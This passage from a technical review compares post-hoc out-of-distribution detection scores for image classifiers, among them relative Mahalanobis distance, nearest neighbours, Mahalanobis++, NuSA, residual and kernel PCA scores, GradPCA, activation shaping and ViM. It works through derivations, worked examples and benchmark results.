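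$\Sigma_0$ equals $\Sigma$ plus the covariance of the class means, so if we rescale the features to make $\Sigma$ the identity matrix, the two Gaussians differ only along directions that separate the class means. In all other directions, the two distances contain the same term, which the subtraction cancels. The $C$ class means span at most $C-1$ directions around their average, so for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 the relative distance depends on at most 9 of 512 directions.

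The effect appears in the earlier worked example, where Q and R differ from P only in directions that don't separate the two classes.

| Input | Feature | Squared distance to nearest class | Squared distance to overall Gaussian | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (6, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.98 | −0.98 |
| Q | (6, 1, 4) | 64 | 64.98 | −0.98 |
| R | (2, −3, 0) | 128 | 128.98 | −0.98 |
| S | (3.5, 3.5, 0) | 50 | 0 | 50 |

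Like the largest probability, the relative distance separates only S from P. But it still does so almost perfectly after we add the 2,045 irrelevant features that reduced the ordinary distance's AUROC to about 70%.

In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the relative distance raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from the ordinary distance's 74.9% to 81.0%, compared with 80.1% for MSP. Among the networks trained from scratch, the largest gain was on DNA sequences from unseen bacteria, from 53.1% to 69.0%. On that task, the ordinary distance reached 66.2% early in training, then got worse as the classifier became more accurate. On a ViT-B/16 pretrained on a large dataset and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the relative distance did slightly worse than the ordinary distance, at 93.1% against 94.4%. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had made most features useful for separating classes,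 which would leave little for the relative distance to cancel.

The subtraction can worsen detection on far-OOD images. Müller and Hein tested an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features and at most 999 directions that separate the class means. Switching to the relative distance lowered the average FPR95 from 75.5% to 64.6% on near-OOD sets but raised it from 32.2% to 61.2% on far-OOD sets.

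### Nearest neighbours

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class forms an ellipsoid of the same shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) avoided this assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. They scale every training feature to length 1, do the same to the test feature, and find the $k$-th closest training feature. With $z = h/\|h\|$ and $z_{(k)}$ for that neighbour, the score is

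$$s_{\text{kNN}} = -\|z - z_{(k)}\|$$

The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them, so the score ranks images by the angle to the $k$-th neighbour. A small distance means many training features lie nearby, which makes the score an estimate of the training density. Sun and colleagues prove that thresholding the score matches the best possible decision based on that estimate if OOD features are spread evenly over the regions where the density is low, which is unlikely for near-OOD features.

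On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a contrastive loss, scaling the features lowered FPR95 by 61 points. Sun and colleagues attribute this to ID features being longer than OOD features. Two long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions, so without scaling, an ID image may seem far from its neighbours. But as noted earlier, ID features aren't longer on every network, and Müller and Hein found that natural OOD photographs, such as those in NINCO, often have longer features than ImageNet images.

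The best $k$ depends on the amount of training data. Sun and colleagues chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. If $k$ is small, a few unusual or mislabelled training images can make an OOD input look familiar. If $k$ is larger than the number of images per class, some of the $k$ nearest neighbours must come from other classes, even for a typical ID image. ImageNet has about 1,200 images per class, so a $k$ of 1,000 is equivalent to most of a class.

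For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with cross-entropy, the average AUROC was 94.6% for nearest neighbours, 93.1% for energy and 86.5% for the Mahalanobis distance. On ImageNet with an ordinary ResNet-50, nearest neighbours had a lower average AUROC than energy, 84.4% against 86.2%. Their FPR95 was 10.9% on textures but 78.2% on the Places scene photographs.

The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of only 55.5% in that ImageNet test. Sun and colleagues conclude that its Gaussian assumption is less plausible with many classes. But later results don't support a general ranking of the two methods. Across the 44 ImageNet models that Müller and Hein tested, the Mahalanobis distance did better, with an average FPR95 of 42.5% compared with 48.9% for nearest neighbours.

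### Feature norms that vary too much

The Mahalanobis distance's performance varies widely even among strong classifiers. Müller and Hein compared SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, with a ViT-B/16 with 84.5%. On NINCO, the distance had an FPR95 of 58.2% with SwinV2-B and 31.3% with the ViT. They traced the difference to the score's assumptions that the features of each class are Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance.

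The first assumption has a consequence that one can check. Müller and Hein prove that if $h$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then

$$P\Big(\big|\,\|h\|^2 - (\operatorname{tr}\Sigma + \|\mu\|^2)\,\big| \ge \epsilon\Big) \le \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\|h\|^2)}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\|h\|^2) = \sum_j \big(2\lambda_j^2 + 4m_j^2\lambda_j\big)$$

where $m_j$ is the component of $\mu$ along the $j$-th eigenvector of $\Sigma$. With many features, the norms of a class should therefore all be close to one value. If 1,024 independent features each have mean 0 and variance 1, for example, the average squared norm is 1,024 with a standard deviation of 45, so the norm itself typically varies by about 2%.

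The bound is weaker if a few directions hold most of the variance, as they do in many networks. A more direct test is to draw random features from the fitted Gaussians and compare their norms with those of the real features. Müller and Hein did this for SwinV2-B. The simulated norms varied little, while the real ones varied much more, both within and between classes, and had heavy tails. The ViT's norms roughly matched the Gaussian model's predictions.

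To check the second assumption, they measured how much each class's variance differs from the shared variance. They divided the difference by the shared variance, squared the ratio, and averaged over random directions and all classes. The average was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the ViT, which correspond to typical deviations of about 51% and 22%.

On SwinV2-B, images with longer feature vectors got larger Mahalanobis distances, whether they were ID or OOD. The detector flagged every OOD image when Müller and Hein doubled the length of the OOD feature vectors, and accepted every one as ID when they halved the length or shrank it to zero.

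The formula can make a zero vector look in-distribution. The squared distance of training features from their own class mean averages exactly $d$, or 1,024 for SwinV2-B, because each of the $d$ directions contributes 1 on average. A typical in-distribution feature is therefore quite far from its class mean. The squared distance from the origin to the mean of class $c$ is $\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$, and the detector accepts the zero vector if this is below the threshold for even one class. Classes with long, variable features inflate the shared covariance, which brings the means of other classes closer to the origin by this distance.

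Plain black images can pass the test this way because they contain no variation to activate the network's filters, so they often produce short features near the origin. Bitterwolf and colleagues had earlier collected 17 kinds of simple synthetic images, such as single colours and noise, as unit tests for detectors. With failure defined as accepting at least 10% of the images of one kind, the Mahalanobis distance failed 10 of the 17 tests on SwinV2-B and 14 on a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP.

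### Scaling every feature to length 1

*Mahalanobis++* makes one change, dividing every feature by its norm both when estimating the class means and covariance and when scoring a test image. A black image's feature then has the same length as any other, so the image can be mistaken for in-distribution only if its feature's direction resembles that of a training class. With this change, the distance passed all 17 unit tests on SwinV2-B, the CLIP model and a ConvNeXtV2.

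Normalized features can't be exactly Gaussian, because they all lie on a sphere. But on SwinV2-B they were closer to Gaussian than the original features, and the measure of variance mismatch fell from 0.26 to 0.12.

The next table gives FPR95 on NINCO in percent. ConvNeXtV2-L is a large modern convolutional network. The two ViT-B/16 models started from the same pretrained weights. The "augreg" recipe for augmentation and regularization produced the first of them. The last row gives the average over all 44 models.

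| Classifier | Accuracy | MSP | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Relative | Relative, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 87.1 | 48.2 | 57.2 | 58.2 | 31.3 | 48.2 | 34.4 |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 84.5 | 56.8 | 67.7 | 31.3 | 35.7 | 35.2 | 37.1 |
| ViT-B/16, augreg2 | 85.1 | 62.1 | 64.0 | 69.8 | 45.9 | 58.5 | 44.5 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 88.2 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 34.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 | 21.4 |
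| ResNet-50 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 83.7 | 69.9 | 61.0 | 58.2 | 56.9 |
| Mean of 44 | 84.4 | 58.9 | 61.5 | 53.8 | 42.9 | 49.2 | 43.2 |

ConvNeXtV2-L's FPR95 of 18.4% was the lowest on NINCO for any model and method in the comparison. Normalization improved the relative distance less, and the two normalized distances performed almost equally well on average. One likely reason is that the relative score subtracts one distance from another, and much of the harmful variation in norm affects both.

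The two ViT-B/16 models differ only in fine-tuning, which used different learning rates and augmentations. The second is slightly more accurate, but its FPR95 without normalization is more than twice as high. Architecture and pretraining data alone therefore don't determine whether a network's features suit the Mahalanobis distance.

Normalization reduced the 44 models' mean FPR95, averaged over five OOD sets, from 42.5% to 34.9% and helped 41 of the models. Two of the exceptions were augreg models, whose norms already varied little. The third was the ResNet-50 in the table. Its average FPR95 fell from 75.5% to 65.4% on near-OOD sets but rose from 32.2% to 43.0% on far-OOD sets. The norm apparently helped to detect far-OOD images on this network, and normalization discards it. One can use ID images alone to check how much the norms vary, but whether the norms separate ID from OOD images depends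 on the OOD data.

### Two scores from 2026

Two recent scores try to describe the training features more compactly. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) based *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* on a measure of diversity. For $N$ normalized features, let $K_{ij}$ be the cosine between features $i$ and $j$ divided by $N$. Their diversity is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}$$

which is 1 if all the features are identical and $N$ if they are all perpendicular. The novelty of a test image for class $c$ is the increase in the log of this diversity when its feature joins the training features of that class.

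To make this fast, Pasarkar and Dieng keep only the direction $u_c$ in which the uncentred features of the class are largest, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_c$. For a class with many images, the novelty multiplied by the number of images is then approximately

$$2 - \frac{2\,(u_c\cdot z)^2}{\lambda_c}$$

If a class is compact, $u_c$ is close to the direction of its mean, so the diversity calculation reduces to the squared cosine between the test feature and a typical direction of the class. The final score sums the novelty over the most probable classes, weighting each by a power of its softmax probability, and can subtract a similar term for the whole training set.

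On three ImageNet classifiers, Pasarkar and Dieng's score had an average FPR95 of 39.0% and an average AUROC of 88.5%, compared with 45.1% and 86.8% for the normalized relative Mahalanobis distance. Much of this lead seems to come from the probability weights. Giving the Mahalanobis score the same kind of weights raised its average AUROC to 88.3%. On ResNet-50, replacing the weighted sum in Pasarkar and Dieng's score with the smallest class novelty lowered AUROC from 89.3% to 85.0%.

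In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) divide the training images of each class into clusters and define a box for each cluster by the smallest and largest value of every monitored variable. The variables include the normalized last feature and summaries of earlier convolutional layers, such as the share of positions at which a channel is active. For a test image, they count how many variables fall outside each box of the predicted class. The score is the negative of the lowest count.

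A box is easy to update, because a new training image can only widen its ranges. But a single unusual training image can widen them too much, so Yahiaoui and colleagues suggest leaving out images that the network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence. Boxes also miss unusual combinations of feature values. If two features always rise together in the training data, an image with one high and one low can still lie inside every range.

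### Data, memory and computation

All these scores need ID training images, which users of a published model may not have. The Mahalanobis distances and the Vendi score also need class labels. The table compares the storage these scores need for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using the last feature and four bytes per number. The network's weights take about 100 MB.

| Score | Stored values | Size |
|---|---|---|
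| Nearest neighbours | 1.2 million features | 9.8 GB |
| Mahalanobis | 1,000 class means and one covariance matrix | 25 MB |
| Relative Mahalanobis | As above, plus an overall mean and covariance | 42 MB |
| Bounding boxes, one per class | Two limits per feature and class | 16 MB |
| Vendi novelty | One direction and one eigenvalue per class | 8 MB |

Exact neighbour search compares the test feature with every stored one, which takes about 2.5 billion multiplications per image. With an optimised search library, Sun and colleagues measured 10.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 7.0 for MSP. Storing only a random 1% of the training features removed almost all the extra time. If the training data change, the user has to update the stored features and any search index built on them.

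The Mahalanobis distance takes little computation if one does the steps in the right order. Pasarkar and Dieng describe the computation as proportional to $Cd^2$, and on ResNet-50 they measured 64.7 milliseconds per image for the normalized relative distance and 0.8 for their own score. Computation proportional to $Cd^2$ means multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ separately for each class, which takes about 4.2 billion multiplications. One can get the same result by transforming the class means once in advance with a matrix $A$ for which $A^\top A = \Sigma^{-1}$, transforming each test feature once, and then computing ordinary Euclidean distances. This takes $d^2 + Cd$, or about 6.2 million, multiplications, so most of the measured gap is probably avoidable.

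Inverting the covariance matrix causes more serious problems. The rank of $\Sigma$ is at most $N-C$, so with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the inverse doesn't exist for fewer than 3,048 training images. It also doesn't exist if some feature is zero for every image. When the inverse does exist, it depends most on the smallest variances, so small errors in estimating them have the largest effect. With too few images, these estimates tend to be too low, which makes new ID images seem farther away than the training images. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$ makes the inverse stable, but it also gives less weight to the low-variance directions that helped to detect house numbers.

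Nearest-neighbour scores avoid the inverse, but they can be distorted by hubs, which are training features that are among the nearest neighbours of very many other points. The average squared distance from a point $a$ to a random training feature is $\|a-\mu_0\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_0$, so a feature near the centre of the data is closer than average to everything. In many dimensions, distances between points are fairly similar, so this small difference can decide which points are nearest. An OOD input may then get a high score because it is close to a hub, even if it resembles no class. A large $k$ reduces the risk, since one hub can be only one of the $k$ neighbours.

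## Feature directions the classifier ignores

Distance scores compare an image's whole feature vector with those of the training images. Other scores use only part of the vector, either the component that the last layer removes or the component in directions where training features hardly vary. These two components can be very different, although papers often discuss them together.

### NuSA

Cook, Zare and Gader introduced null space analysis, or NuSA, in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*. It splits a feature into a component in the span of the class weights and a component in the null space of $W$:

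$$h = P_W h + (I - P_W)h, \qquad P_W = W^\top(WW^\top)^{-1}W$$

The score is the share of the feature's length that lies inside the span:

$$s_{\text{NuSA}} = \frac{\|P_W h\|}{\|h\|}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between $h$ and the span. In the first version of the worked example, P, R and S all score 1, while Q scores 0.84 because its third coordinate lies in the null space. A feature pointing in a random direction would score about $\sqrt{C/d}$, or 0.70 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 0.14 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

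A null-space change doesn't affect a layer's output, however large the change is. Cook, Zare and Gader illustrate this by adding noise sampled from a null space to a photograph. A person would see at once that the result is corrupted, but the network's confidence in its prediction is exactly the same as for the original.

They also argue that one can find such noise for any deeper layer by taking an input whose features lie in that layer's null space and adding it to the photograph. This doesn't follow, because the layers in between are nonlinear, so the features of a sum are not the sum of the features. Instead, one has to search for an image whose features differ from the original's by a null-space vector.

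NuSA was not originally a post-hoc score, because Cook, Zare and Gader added a term to the training loss to keep the known classes inside the span. The printed term seems to have the wrong sign, since minimizing it would push training images into the null space, while the test rule rejects images with a large null-space component.

The NuSA experiments used small networks trained on some of the CIFAR-10 classes, with the other classes as outliers. NuSA did better than several standard outlier detectors but worse than nearest neighbours and two other methods. The networks' inputs were features from a WideResNet that had been trained on all ten classes, including those used as outliers.

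The score also works without special training. Wang and colleagues computed it on BiT and got an AUROC of 95.5% on Textures. The best probability or logit score they tested there, KL matching, got 86.9%.

### The residual score

The residual score replaces the span of the class weights with a space estimated from training features. Wang and colleagues compute it in three steps:

1. Move the origin of the feature space to $o = -W^{+}b$. If $W$ has full row rank, the logits are then $W(h - o)$, with no separate bias.
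2. Collect the shifted training features $h_i - o$ as the rows of a matrix $X$, and compute the eigenvectors of $X^\top X$. The $D$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the principal space. The other $d - D$ form the columns of a matrix $R$.
3. Measure how much of a test feature lies outside the principal space:
$$s_{\text{res}} = -\|R^\top(h - o)\|$$

Unlike ordinary principal component analysis (PCA), this doesn't subtract the mean of the training features, so the direction of the mean can be one of the principal directions. The score needs no class labels and no inverse of a covariance matrix. It ignores directions inside the principal space and weights all directions outside it equally, whereas the Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction.

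A natural choice for $D$ is the number of classes, with one direction for each. This isn't possible when there are more classes than features, so Wang and colleagues suggest a value between $d/3$ and $2d/3$ in that case. They set $D$ to 1,000 for BiT and 512 for ViT-B/16. The results of ViM, their method that combines the residual with logits, changed little when they varied $D$ over a wide range.

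The raw residual depends on the length of the feature. Halving $h - o$ halves the residual, so a short feature can pass as in-distribution even if it points in an unusual direction. NuSA avoids this by dividing by the feature's length.

### Ignored directions and low-variance directions

NuSA's null space comes from the weights, while the residual space comes from the training data, so a direction can belong to one and not the other. The two are easy to confuse on a network with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, because the null space and the space outside 1,000 principal directions both have 1,048 dimensions.

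Suppose a classifier has four features and no bias, and its two logits are the first two features. Training feature vectors vary widely along the first and third axes and stay near zero along the other two. With $D = 2$, the first and third axes span the principal space. The table shows what changes when a feature vector moves along each axis.

| Axis | Training variation | Logits | Null-space component | Residual |
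|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large | Change | Same | Same |
| 2 | Small | Change | Same | Changes |
| 3 | Large | Same | Changes | Same |
| 4 | Small | Same | Changes | Changes |

The second and third axes distinguish the two ideas. A large value on the second is unusual and affects the prediction. A large value on the third affects no logit, but it is common in the training data, so it does little to indicate whether an input is OOD.

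The residual doesn't depend on a null space. ViT-B/16's null space normally contains only the zero vector, so NuSA gives every image a score of 1. The residual still had an average AUROC of 92.9% on this model in Wang and colleagues' tests.

Zöngür and colleagues compared the two kinds of directions on ResNet-50. As described earlier, the softmax-invariant direction, which has almost no weight in $W$, overlaps most with the direction in which training features vary most. They also tested sets of directions. For each set, they kept only the feature's component in those directions and computed its average cosine similarity to the most similar training components. The table gives AUROC in percent.

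| Component kept | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the 512 highest-variance directions | 64.1 | 71.6 |
| Same, but with the softmax-invariant direction counted as having no variance | 65.7 | 90.6 |
| Null space of $W$ | 66.4 | 92.2 |
| Null space plus directions with small singular values | 67.5 | 92.7 |

For the last row, they included enough weak directions that the kept and discarded components of training features had about the same average length.

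The null space did 21 points better than the low-variance directions on far-OOD images. Adding the softmax-invariant direction to the low-variance set closed most of that gap. This direction can't be essential, however, because the null space doesn't include it and still did well. It may help by giving the kept components a large shared part, so that the cosine depends on the size of the rest relative to that part.

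The first row also doesn't show that the residual score is poor, because Zöngür and colleagues compared the directions of the components, while the residual score uses their length.

### Kernel PCA

The principal space is flat, so it also contains points that combine training features in ways that never occur. In the worked example, S lies halfway between the two classes and has a residual of zero. Kernel PCA maps the features nonlinearly before applying PCA.

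Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use two mappings. The first only scales each feature to length 1, giving $z = h/\|h\|$. The second approximates the Gaussian kernel

$$k(z, z') = e^{-\gamma\|z - z'\|^2}$$

which is close to 1 for nearby features and close to 0 for distant ones. Applying it directly would require comparing every pair of training images. Random Fourier features avoid this by computing $M$ numbers for each image,

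$$\phi_i(z) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{M}}\,\cos(\omega_i \cdot z + u_i)$$

where the $\omega_i$ are random Gaussian vectors and the $u_i$ are random angles. The inner product of two such vectors is approximately $k(z, z')$. The rest is ordinary PCA. One subtracts the training mean, keeps the leading directions and uses the negative length of what remains as the score.

With a large $\gamma$, an input like S has almost no similarity to the training features on either side of it, so its mapped vector is nearly perpendicular to theirs and has a large residual. The score therefore behaves partly like a nearest-neighbour distance. Fang and colleagues in fact derived their mappings from the nearest-neighbour score.

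On an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, the Gaussian version had an average FPR95 of 48.6%, compared with 58.4% for scaling alone and 54.0% for nearest neighbours. The Gaussian version took about 0.09 milliseconds to score a feature, while the neighbour search took 15.6 milliseconds. The scaling is still necessary, because a Gaussian kernel on unscaled features did very badly.

In a longer follow-up, *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection: Non-Linear Kernel Selection and Approximation*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) explain why. ID and OOD features often differ in length, so the ID mean is a poor centre for OOD features. As an alternative to random Fourier features, they also describe each image by its similarity to a set of training images. They choose the training images with the lowest energy scores, to cover the edge of the training data better. This brings some information from the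 logits into a feature score.

### GradPCA

Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, apply PCA to gradients instead of features. For each image, they compute the gradient of a single output, such as the largest logit, with respect to some of the network's weights. The default is the weights of the last hidden layer. The method then has three steps:

1. Average the gradients of the training images within each class, and subtract the overall mean $\bar g$.
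2. Apply PCA to the $C$ class averages, and keep enough directions to hold 99% of their variance. This requires only a $C$-by-$C$ matrix, even if there are millions of weights.
3. For a test image with gradient $g$, compute the share of the centred gradient that lies in the space $P$ of those directions:
$$s_{\text{GradPCA}} = \frac{\|P(g - \bar g)\|}{\|g - \bar g\|}$$

The approach relies on the observation that images of the same class tend to have similar gradients in well-trained classifiers. ID gradients should then lie close to a space with at most about $C$ dimensions.

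These are not simply directions that the classifier ignores. If the last hidden layer is fully connected, with $h = \varphi(Ag_0)$ for an earlier activation vector $g_0$, the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to $A$ is

$$\big(w_{\hat y} \odot \varphi'(Ag_0)\big)\,g_0^\top$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The gradient contains the predicted class's row of $W$, so GradPCA uses class information that the residual lacks. This may be one reason why it did better than kernel PCA on two ImageNet-trained ResNets, with average AUROCs of 82.1% and 90.2% compared with 78.8% and 78.7%.

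The paper defines the default output as the largest logit in one passage and as the average logit in another. The difference could matter, because the gradient of the average logit is almost zero in a network where weight decay has removed the mean row of $W$.

Seleznova and colleagues also prove a result that holds for features as well as gradients. If the vectors of all ID images lie in a linear subspace and the mapping from images to vectors is continuous, then any image whose vector is outside that subspace is outside the support of the ID distribution. An OOD image can still have a vector inside the subspace.

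In practice, training vectors vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so the theorem alone would reject almost nothing. A second version allows for an estimated covariance that differs from the true one by at most $\epsilon$. It assumes that the true matrix has rank $C$, with smallest non-zero eigenvalue $\lambda_C$, and guarantees that an image is OOD if the squared share is below

$$1 - \frac{2\epsilon}{\lambda_C - \epsilon}$$

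This threshold reaches zero when $\epsilon$ is a third of $\lambda_C$, and the guarantee then covers no images. The score may still rank images well for reasons outside the theorem.

### Why ignored directions carry a signal

Zöngür and colleagues suggest that directions with no effect on the prediction help to detect OOD inputs because the loss leaves these directions close to their random initial state. Features from random networks can be useful for many tasks, and training on the known classes would not have distorted the features along these directions.

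There is some support for this in the gradient of the loss with respect to the feature, which is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = W^\top(p - y)$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to a feature vector is a combination of the rows of $W$, so it has no component in the null space of $W$. If training could update each feature vector directly, the vector's null-space component would never change.

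But training changes the encoder's weights, not the features directly. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the feature of image $x$ with respect to those weights. A small gradient step on image $x$ changes the feature of another image $x'$ by about

$$\Delta h(x') \approx -\eta\,J(x')\,J(x)^\top W^\top(p - y)$$

The matrix $J(x')J(x)^\top$ generally maps the vector outside the span of the class weights. Even a single ReLU layer does this, because it sets the change in every inactive feature to zero and keeps the change in the others. $W$ also changes during training, so a direction in the final null space may have affected the logits earlier. And the encoder's earlier layers learn edges, textures and object parts that contribute to every feature, including its null-space component.

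Measurements of trained networks are also evidence against the idea that features keep their random initial variation in the directions the classifier ignores. Seleznova and colleagues point to neural collapse, in which the last-layer features of training images concentrate in a space of about $C$ dimensions. This would not happen if the features kept their random variation in all the other directions. Computing the null-space score on an untrained encoder, and again at intervals during training, would test the idea directly.

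A weaker version of the account is more plausible. Classification training encourages the network to make images of a class alike in the directions that affect the logits, and this may also pull OOD images toward known classes. Training shapes the other directions too, but they can keep more information about how an image differs from the training data. In Zöngür and colleagues' experiments, the cosine score had a far-OOD AUROC of 92.7% with the component that $W$ mostly ignores, 87.8% with the whole feature and 76.3% with the component that determines the prediction.

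Zhu and He (2024) argue instead, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on Subspace Projection of High-Dimensional Features*, that training draws ID features toward the span of the weights, while OOD features, which the network never sees, stay farther away. They measured the angle between the last convolutional features of a DenseNet and the span of the next layer's weights. Used alone, the angle had AUROCs of 97% to 98% with CIFAR-10 as ID data and 93% to 94% with CIFAR-100. However, they trained the network with a loss that includes a penalty to keep the weight vectors independent, so the results may not carry over to ordinary cross-entropy.

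The angle also mixes evidence from the null space with evidence from the span. Suppose an ID feature and an OOD feature both have a null-space component of length 3, but their components inside the span have lengths 6 and 3. Their NuSA scores are 0.89 and 0.71, even though their null-space components could be identical. The difference comes entirely from the components inside the span, which determine the logits, so the energy score may already detect it. Zöngür and colleagues' null-space score avoids this problem by discarding the component inside the span.

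### Unfamiliar species and small residuals

NuSA and the residual score are class-agnostic. They use one space for all the classes and don't measure whether an input resembles any particular class. If an unfamiliar flower has the same kinds of petals and leaves as the daisies in ImageNet, its feature is mostly a combination of familiar directions, and little of it lies outside the principal space.

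Wang and colleagues measured the average residual norm on BiT. It was 4.65 for the plants in iNaturalist, 5.04 for OpenImage-O, 5.16 for ImageNet-O and 8.16 for Textures. The residual score's AUROC increased in the same order, from 76.8% on iNaturalist to 97.7% on Textures. Even the largest softmax probability had a higher AUROC on iNaturalist, at 87.9%.

Zöngür and colleagues found a similar pattern. On near-OOD images, the component that $W$ mostly ignores had an AUROC of 67.5%, compared with 70.2% for the component that determines the prediction. On MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, the component that $W$ mostly ignores had an AUROC of 96.4% on Textures but only 70.4% on iNaturalist and 64.8% on photographs of places.

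But the weakness depends on the encoder as well as the score. With ViT-B/16, the residual score's AUROC was 98.6% on iNaturalist and 92.2% on Textures. Wang and colleagues note that pretraining on ImageNet-21K exposed this network to a much wider range of classes. It may therefore have learned plant features that the 1,000 ImageNet classes rarely use. If so, an unfamiliar species would leave a large residual.

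## Scores that combine stages

The residual score misses unfamiliar flowers whose features resemble those of known ones, and energy misses any difference that lies in the null space. Many methods therefore combine features with logits. A combined score can do better than its parts because none of them is the best possible score, even though the logits add no information to the feature. Some methods edit the feature before computing energy, some add or multiply two scores, and some split the feature and score each part.

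### Clipping, pruning and rescaling

In a ResNet-50, the average activation over ImageNet images is nearly the same for every feature. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the averages for OOD images vary much more and have sharp positive peaks. A few such peaks can be enough to produce a large logit. *ReAct* (2021) therefore limits every feature to a threshold $c$,

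$$\bar h_j = \min(h_j, c)$$

and computes the logits and the energy from $\bar h$. The threshold is a percentile of the activations on ID images, such as the 90th.

ASH, from *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), keeps only the largest activations of each image. The ASH-P variant sets the others to zero and changes nothing else. ASH-B also gives all the remaining activations the same value, and ASH-S multiplies them by $e^r$, where

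$$r = \frac{\sum_j h_j}{\sum_{j \in \text{top}} h_j}$$

SCALE, from *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023), multiplies the whole feature by $e^r$ without pruning any activations. The ratio $r$ is close to 1 if a few activations dominate and larger if they are more evenly spread.

Suppose an ID image has ten features with values 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, while an OOD image has 7, 2, 1, 1, 1 and five zeros. A class whose weights are all 1 gives both images a logit of 12. The table shows this logit after each edit, with a ReAct threshold of 2.5 and the two largest activations as the top group.

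| Rule | ID logit | OOD logit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 |
| ReAct | 12 | 7.5 |
| ASH-P | 4.5 | 9 |
| ASH-S | 64.8 | 34.1 |
| SCALE | 172.7 | 45.5 |

Pruning alone favours the OOD image here, and the rescaling reverses this. Published results also suggest that the rescaling matters more than the pruning. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, ASH-P had an average AUROC of 82.7% and ASH-S 90.0%. On ImageNet, SCALE improved on ASH-S by 1.7 points on near-OOD sets and 0.3 points on far-OOD sets. *AdaSCALE* (2025) adjusts the scaling according to an estimate of how OOD each input is.

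If there is no bias, SCALE multiplies every logit by $e^r$, so the energy of a confident prediction becomes roughly $e^r$ times its largest logit. SCALE therefore approximately multiplies two scores, the largest logit and $e^r$, which is a class-agnostic measure of how evenly the activity is spread. Temperature scaling also multiplies all the logits by one number, but it uses the same number for every image.

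*Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* credits SCALE with preserving classification accuracy, which clipping and pruning reduce. This advantage is small in practice, because one can classify with the original logits and use the edited ones only for detection, which only requires applying the last layer twice.

### Why the rules fail on some networks

The three rules were made for features like those of ResNet-50, which are averages of ReLU outputs and so are never negative. ViT-B/16 takes its features from a layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of each feature vector, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each feature. Many of the resulting values are negative. A large negative value raises a logit if its weight is also negative, but ASH sets all negative values to zero.

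The ratio $r$ also no longer measures how evenly the activity is spread. Before the learned scale and shift, the features of every image sum to zero, so $r$ would be 0 and $e^r$ would be 1 for all of them. Any variation in $r$ after the scale and shift depends on the learned parameters.

In Yang and colleagues' tests on ViT-B/16, energy had an average AUROC of 79.3%, SCALE 71.0% and ASH 36.8%. The last figure means that OOD images usually scored higher than ID images. On ResNet-50, SCALE raised energy's average from 82.0% to 86.7%, and ASH raised it to 83.7%.

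ReAct outperformed energy on both networks, reaching 81.8% on ViT-B/16 and 86.2% on ResNet-50. Clipping changes only unusually high values, so it leaves most of a signed feature intact. But ReAct can fail on convolutional networks as well. On RepVGG, Wang and colleagues got an AUROC of 49.1% with ReAct and 76.4% with plain energy. They clipped at the 99th percentile because the recommended 90th did much worse on BiT and ViT-B/16. It isn't clear how to discover this from ID images alone.

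### ViM

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, adds an imaginary "unknown" class to the classifier. The logit of this class comes from the residual, the part of the feature outside the principal space. Wang and colleagues compute the score in three steps:

1. Compute the length of the residual, $\|R^\top(h-o)\|$.
2. Multiply it by a constant $\alpha$ to get the virtual logit $l_0$. The constant makes the virtual logit as large as the largest real logit, on average over $K$ training images:
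$$l_0 = \alpha\,\|R^\top(h-o)\|, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \max_c l_c^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \|R^\top(h_i-o)\|}$$
3. Append $l_0$ to the real logits and apply softmax. The probability of the virtual class is
$$p_0 = \frac{e^{l_0}}{e^{l_0} + \sum_c e^{l_c}}$$

A high $p_0$ indicates an OOD input. The odds $p_0/(1-p_0)$ equal $e^{l_0}/\sum_c e^{l_c}$, because the denominators cancel. Taking the log and changing the sign gives a score that ranks images in the same way and is higher for ID images:

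$$s_{\text{ViM}} = \log\sum_c e^{l_c} - \alpha\,\|R^\top(h-o)\|$$

ViM is therefore energy minus a scaled residual, and the softmax step is unnecessary.

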